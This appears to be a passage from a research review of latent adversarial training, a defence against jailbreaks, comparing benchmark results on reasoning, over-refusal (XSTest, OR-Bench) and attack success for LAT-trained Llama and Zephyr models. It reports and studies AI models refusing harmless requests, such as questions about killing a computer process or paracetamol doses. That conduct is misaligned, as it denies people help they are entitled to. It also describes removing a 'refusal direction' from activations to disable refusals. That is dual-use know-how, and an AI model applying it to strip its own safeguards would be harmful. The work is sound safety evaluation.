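| TruthfulQA, one correct option (%) | 30.7 | 28.6 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct options (%) | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| *The model writes an answer* | | |
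| GSM8K (%) | 24.4 | 7.7 |
| MT-Bench, first turn (0 to 1) | 0.687 | 0.238 |
| MT-Bench, second turn (0 to 1) | 0.577 | 0.138 |

Blanket refusal would produce this pattern. Suppose the grader gives every refusal the minimum of 0.1, and the model's other answers are as good as ever. If it refuses a share $r$ of the MT-Bench prompts, its average is

$$0.632\,(1 - r) + 0.1\,r = 0.189$$

which gives $r \approx 0.83$. The model's score on harmless prompts fits, since it fell from 78 to 13. For GSM8K, the model would have to refuse about 68 percent of the problems. On this reading, Llama-2 may have kept most of its arithmetic and simply stopped offering it. Garbled or looping text would give similar scores, however. Le and colleagues checked their own models for loops but mention no such check for LAT.

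The system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) could have strengthened the model's newly trained tendency to refuse. Le and colleagues list the prompt used in the LAT baseline, a long paragraph telling the model to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content and to explain why if a question makes no sense. Alternatively, if this prompt accompanied the harmless text during training but not the test questions, the protection from the benign loss might not have carried over. Either way, the prompt is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the LAT version of Llama-3 did reasonably well on MT-Bench.

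This result should count for little in judging the method. It shows that following the recipe can produce an unusable chatbot, which a developer would notice within minutes of talking to it, but not that the model in the targeted paper was unusable.

### Re-trained versions and rival methods

Re-training explains a lot of the damage on ARC as well. *MIXAT* reports that re-training Llama-3 with the official code did not reproduce the released checkpoint's resistance to attacks. At least one attack succeeded on 40 percent of harmful requests to the released checkpoint and on 67.5 percent of requests to the re-trained one. The re-trained model also scored 15 points lower on ARC-Easy. Losing both protection and accuracy suggests a badly tuned run rather than the familiar trade-off between them. Zephyr is an even clearer case, because attacks on it succeeded almost as often as attacks on the original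 model, so it lost accuracy on ARC with practically no gain in protection.

This excuses the method only up to a point. The LAT paper acknowledges that the method is sensitive to its settings, and a developer who adopts it will also be re-training it on a new model. If competent researchers using the official code often get poor results, that is a practical drawback of the method.

Everyone who ran these tests was also promoting a rival defence, so even honest researchers had a reason to tune their own method more thoroughly than LAT. Le and colleagues describe a search over many settings for their own method but none for LAT. The *MIXAT* team, to their credit, admitted their difficulties and tested the released checkpoint alongside their own versions. Sheshadri's team had the same incentive when they compared LAT with R2D2. Tests of a released checkpoint are the fairest, since the people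 who tuned it wanted LAT to succeed.

Two other comparisons suggest that LAT need not ruin a model's arithmetic. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* reports one average over ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and TruthfulQA for targeted LAT models that its team trained as baselines. Llama-3's average fell from 63.9 to 61.9, Qwen2.5-7B's from 79.4 to 75.1 and Mistral-7B's from 58.1 to 56.8. Llama-3's two-point fall is a net loss of six points across the three tests. If it had lost 30 points on GSM8K, as in the test by Le and colleagues, it would have needed a combined gain of about 24 points on the other two, which is very unlikely.

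Merzouk and colleagues report that LAT did not compromise Qwen3-8B's utility, including on GSM8K, when they stopped training as scores began to fall. On Llama-3, they describe LAT and their own method as comparable on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Two months earlier, Le and colleagues found a 28-point gap on GSM8K between LAT and a version of that method. The obvious difference between the two studies is how long LAT trained, though the system prompt also changed. If training time is the cause, arithmetic ability is preserved at first and declines as the model becomes harder to attack. Merzouk and colleagues show LAT's scores only as bars in a chart, so the size of any remaining loss is uncertain.

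Together, these results make a poor recipe or overlong training the most likely cause of the worst losses. The exception is Llama-3's GSM8K score. If Le and colleagues did use the checkpoint that the LAT authors released, then their own tuning did not cause the loss, and the released model lost well over a third of its score on school arithmetic.

### Separating the explanations

A small test could settle that point: run GSM8K on the released Llama-3 checkpoint and on the original, with the same prompts, the chat template on, and no system prompt. If the LAT model scores near 75 percent, Le and colleagues probably tested a different model or used a prompt format that happened to lower its score. If it scores near 46 percent, the loss is real for users, and its cause still has to be found.

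Reading a hundred of the failed replies would mostly show why the model failed. Briefly retraining it on a few dozen arithmetic problems that aren't in the test would settle what was still unclear, provided the original model gets the same training for comparison.

| Cause | What the failed replies contain | After brief practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Slips in the working | Gap closes slowly, if at all |
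| Refusal | Apologies and no working | Gap closes quickly |
| Changed format | The right number where the program doesn't look | Gap closes quickly |

The equivalent check for ARC is to score the re-trained Zephyr on the same questions by letter and by full answer, each with and without the template. If the model does well by letter, it has retained its science knowledge. If it fails in all four conditions, it has probably lost that knowledge.

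The same session could also test tasks missing from these papers' main results, such as writing programs, answering questions about a long document, working in languages other than English and operating other software. Programming is the best one to start with because a single wrong step can make a program fail, as it can a GSM8K solution, and a benign loss computed on chat text only weakly penalizes losing the ability to program.

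## Refusals of harmless requests

Science and arithmetic questions rarely sound dangerous, so they are a poor test of over-refusal. Safety training is more likely to make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this with the benign compliance rate, which LAT barely changed. Later tests with more provocative requests produced far more refusals.

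### Style, subject and stock phrases

GPT-4 imitated the style of the harmful training requests, so the test can show whether a model has learned to refuse blunt commands regardless of content, as R2D2 did. The harmless counterpart of a request for a script that exploits a software vulnerability might be "Write a script that renames my holiday photos". The high scores are good evidence that LAT did not make the two chatbots refuse such commands.

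A harmless request can also sound dangerous because of its subject. A model might rename photos but refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The original Llama-3 answered all of GPT-4's requests, so few of them can have been close to what it would refuse.

The scoring also has gaps, because a program that only searches for stock refusal phrases counts unhelpful replies and even gibberish as compliant. For example, if a user asks for a letter disputing a parking fine and the model replies that fines are stressful and clear communication is important, the program counts the reply as compliant even though the user has no letter.

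In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested the reliability of this kind of scoring by comparing phrase matching with their own hand labels for replies to 250 safe prompts. The figures are percentages of prompts refused, and the hand labels include partial refusals, in which a model objects but also answers.

| | Hand labels | Phrase matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B with its original system prompt | 59.6 | 48.4 |
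| Llama-2-70B without it | 29.6 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B with a safety prompt | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4 | 13.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Phrase matching was off by as much as 11 points, in both directions. For example, it counted GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". It still ranked the models in the right order. It may work better on LAT models, because they train on refusals from a single chatbot and probably repeat a few standard wordings. The choice of requests is therefore a bigger weakness of the compliance rate than the scoring is.

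### XSTest and the released checkpoint

XSTest's 250 safe prompts use words or topics that also appear in unsafe ones. The prompts fall into ten types of 25 each, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about history. When one prompt asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama-2-70B replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal drugs. Röttger and colleagues attribute such mistakes to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts to a word like "kill" or "coke" without using the rest of the sentence to interpret it.

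*MIXAT* reports XSTest results for the released Llama-3 checkpoint and several other defences. The table also shows results on 40 simple harmless requests and the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded. All figures are percentages.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Simple requests answered | XSTest prompts answered | At least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 98.0 | 90.0 |
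| LAT, released checkpoint | 100.0 | 63.6 | 40.0 |
| LAT, re-trained | 97.5 | 84.4 | 67.5 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 65.0 | 48.4 | 82.5 |
| Rephrased requests | 100.0 | 84.4 | 70.0 |
| *MIXAT*'s own defence | 85.0 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| The same, with gibberish suffixes added | 92.5 | 47.6 | 15.0 |

The released checkpoint answered all 40 simple requests, in line with the targeted paper's 99.8 percent. On XSTest, it refused 91 prompts, while the original Llama-3 refused five. The standard error from the choice of prompts is only about three points, so this is a large and real change in this checkpoint's behaviour.

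Some of those refusals would bother few users. Röttger and colleagues consider three of their ten prompt types contrived, including one that asks for things like James Bond's social security number. Those three types contain 75 prompts, so even if the LAT model refused all of them, it also refused at least 16 of the more realistic prompts. *MIXAT* doesn't break the refusals down by type, so the number could be much higher.

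No defence in the table beat the released LAT checkpoint on both XSTest and resistance to attack. Training with perturbed embeddings caused more refusals than LAT and left the model easier to attack. *MIXAT*'s own defence gave more protection than LAT, but the model trained with it answered only 40 percent of the XSTest prompts. Developers who want this much protection from adversarial training may have to accept a lot of over-refusal whichever method they choose.

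The ranking is uncertain, however, because XSTest scores vary a lot between training runs. *MIXAT* reports three Zephyr models trained with its own defence, differing only in random seed, that answered 88.4, 74.0 and 62.8 percent of the prompts. The standard deviation was about 13 points, while the average score on the multiple-choice exams varied by only 0.3. If LAT on Llama-3 is similarly variable, its 15-point lead over perturbed embeddings could be due to chance. Its 34-point fall from the original model is harder to attribute to chance. Running XSTest on all three LAT checkpoints that Sheshadri's team released would take little compute and would help show how typical the fall is.

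### OR-Bench-Hard and the missing baseline

XSTest has become easy for some newer chatbots. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70B answers nearly all of it. They built a much larger set by having Mixtral, an open chatbot with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts and turn each into five harmless ones that a cautious model might still refuse. They kept the prompts that a majority of three other models judged safe, about 80,000 in all. OR-Bench-Hard-1K is a subset of around 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. One asks about legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered.

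Le and colleagues report that LAT refused 99.6 percent of this hard set and that their own personality-based method refused 97.3 percent. They take the difference as a sign that their method is better calibrated. But they give no figure for the original model and don't specify which chatbot they tested.

Cui and colleagues report the missing baseline for both candidates. Without a system prompt, Llama-3-8B refused 69.3 percent of the hard set and Llama-2-7B refused 87.4 percent.

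| | If the chatbot was Llama-3 | If it was Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 307 | 126 |
| Le and colleagues' method | 27 | 27 |
| LAT | 4 | 4 |

Both methods eliminated nearly all the answers the original model would have given. They differ by only 23 answers, whereas LAT eliminated 303 on Llama-3 and 122 on Llama-2. This fits Merzouk and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B refused nearly all OR-Bench requests after LAT.

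The baseline comes from a different laboratory, and a difference in system prompts could explain part of the increase. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to be helpful and safe, it refused around 55 percent more of the harmless prompts. Mistral's large model refused only around 10 percent more.

A perfect score on the hard set might not be desirable either. Cui and colleagues' moderators occasionally pass a harmful prompt as safe, and they illustrate the problem with a case where 1.8 percent of the approved prompts are harmful. Choosing the prompts that several models refuse would concentrate these mistakes. If such models were 20 times as likely to refuse a harmful prompt as a harmless one, the harmful share would rise to

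$$\frac{0.018 \times 20}{0.018 \times 20 + 0.982} \approx 27\%$$

unless later checks removed them. The factor of 20 is invented, and the true share is probably lower. Even so, a model that answers four prompts in a thousand is refusing far more than the mislabelled ones.

OR-Bench refusal rates are comparable only within the same subset. In the tests of target-free LAT, the original Llama-3-8B refused just 10 percent of requests, so those tests presumably used the larger, easier subset.

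### One threshold and three tests

LAT can seem to cause no over-refusal on simple requests, a lot on XSTest and almost total refusal on OR-Bench-Hard. A single change in the model might produce all three results. Suppose that the model gives each request a danger score and refuses when the score is above a threshold. Within each test, let the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and let LAT lower the threshold by a fixed amount. We can estimate that amount from XSTest, where the share of prompts answered fell from 98.0 to 63.6 percent:

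$$\Phi^{-1}(0.980) - \Phi^{-1}(0.636) \approx 2.05 - 0.35 = 1.70$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the share answered into the distance between the average score and the threshold, in standard deviations. Applying the same shift of 1.70 to two of Le and colleagues' tests gives these predictions, assuming they used Llama-3 on OR-Bench-Hard.

| | Original model answers (%) | Predicted after LAT (%) | Reported after LAT (%) |
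|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard | 30.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 99 | 74 | 92 |

The prediction is close for OR-Bench-Hard but greatly overestimates refusals of ordinary requests, whose danger scores probably have a different spread. The statistical model is crude, but it explains how the targeted paper's test could miss the change. If the average request in that test was five standard deviations below the threshold, the same shift would leave it 3.3 below, and the language model would still answer 99.95 percent of the requests.

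### Llama-2 at 96 percent and at 13 percent

Le and colleagues' LAT version of Llama-2 answered only 13 percent of their ordinary requests, which is too low for a mild shift to explain. The table compares this result with the targeted paper's compliance rates.

| | Targeted paper (%) | Le and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 97.6 | 78 |
| Llama-2 with LAT | 96.2 | 13 |
| Original Llama-3 | 100.0 | 99 |
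| Llama-3 with LAT | 99.8 | 92 |

The tests clearly differ. Le and colleagues took their "clean" requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing jailbreak defences, and the original Llama-2 refused them about nine times as often as it refused the targeted paper's requests.

The system prompt may explain part of that. For the LAT baseline, Le and colleagues list the prompt that Meta originally recommended for Llama-2. In the XSTest experiments, this prompt raised Llama-2-70B's full refusals from 14 to 38 percent. The model even refused to discuss historical questions that mentioned Hitler. Meta dropped the prompt after criticism from Röttger and colleagues, among others.

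Neither difference accounts for the fall from 78 to 13 percent, which happened within one test. Even if only the LAT model had the system prompt, that would explain about 30 points of the fall, judging by the XSTest results with partial refusals counted, and leave another 35 unexplained. The most likely explanation is again that the Llama-2 model was badly trained, so XSTest is a better guide to what LAT does when it works as intended.

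### Refusal inside a LAT model

A 2025 study by Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, offers a possible reason for the wider refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat with Casper and colleagues' untargeted LAT method, perturbing the fourth layer. They then gave the model 100 pairs of instructions, one harmful and one harmless, and recorded its activations at the last token of each instruction. A typical harmless instruction was a request for three tips for staying healthy.

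Subtracting the harmless activations from the harmful ones gives one difference vector per pair. Singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of the variation in these vectors. If every pair differed in exactly the same way, the first direction would account for all of the variation.

The team also averaged the differences at layer 14 to get a "refusal direction" $\hat r$, and tried to disable refusal by removing that direction from every activation $x$:

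$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x)$$

For example, if $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The last column of the table shows how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused after its own refusal direction was removed.

| | First direction (%) | Second direction (%) | Harmful requests still refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 49.4 | 4.8 | 20.4 |
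| Perturbed embeddings | 43.8 | 4.8 | 38.1 |
| LAT | 54 | 20 | 16.9 |

After LAT, two directions account for about three quarters of the variation, compared with 54 percent in the original model. The paper therefore describes the encoding of refusal as more concentrated, but a forum summary of the work, also titled *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, describes it as "more distributed". Both descriptions can fit the numbers because the second direction accounts for much more of the variation than before, and all the others combined account for less.

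Such an encoding could make the model refuse more harmless requests. If it relies on two broad signals to recognize harmful requests, one alarming word might be enough to trigger a refusal, even in a question about killing a computer process. The same question may match only one of the many specific signals another model uses, which might not be enough. Abbas and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts looked less separate in plots of the LAT model's activations, as we would expect if the model had begun to confuse them.

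But this is only a hypothesis, because the team didn't measure refusals of harmless requests. A request for tips on staying healthy is far from borderline, and the plots show only two dimensions at four of the 32 layers. The study also used untargeted LAT on Llama-2, while the large drop on XSTest came from targeted LAT on Llama-3. Untargeted LAT hardly affected compliance in the targeted paper's test. Recording the released Llama-3 checkpoint's activations on XSTest would test the hypothesis directly. If it is right, the activations for prompts that the checkpoint newly refuses should have moved toward those for harmful prompts.

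### When a skill is present but withheld

A model that over-refuses may or may not have lost anything besides its willingness to answer. The ablation results suggest that it often hasn't. Removing one direction, without any retraining, cut the LAT model's refusal rate on harmful requests to 17 percent. This doesn't show that the model answered well, but it could clearly still do something other than refuse. Removing the same direction and rerunning the 91 refused XSTest prompts would show whether the model can still answer them well.

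Röttger and colleagues argue that refusing harmless requests limits helpfulness but doesn't obviously cause harm, so some of it is acceptable in order to refuse truly unsafe ones. That seems right for a question about video games, but less so for a nurse who asks what dose of paracetamol is dangerous and may need the answer quickly. Rewording the question might get an answer, but many people would give up.

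The cost depends mainly on what people ask. If a share $s$ of a user's requests resemble XSTest prompts, and LAT changes nothing else, the additional share refused is

$$s \times (0.980 - 0.636) = 0.344\,s$$

Someone who asks mostly about recipes and holidays, with $s$ at 1 percent, would see about one extra refusal in every 300 requests. A poisons helpline or a computer security team, with $s$ at 30 percent, would see about one in every ten. The targeted paper's 99.8 percent compliance describes the first user's experience fairly well, but not that of the helpline or the security team. A hospital could estimate its own rate of extra refusals by giving both models a few hundred questions its staff have asked in the past.
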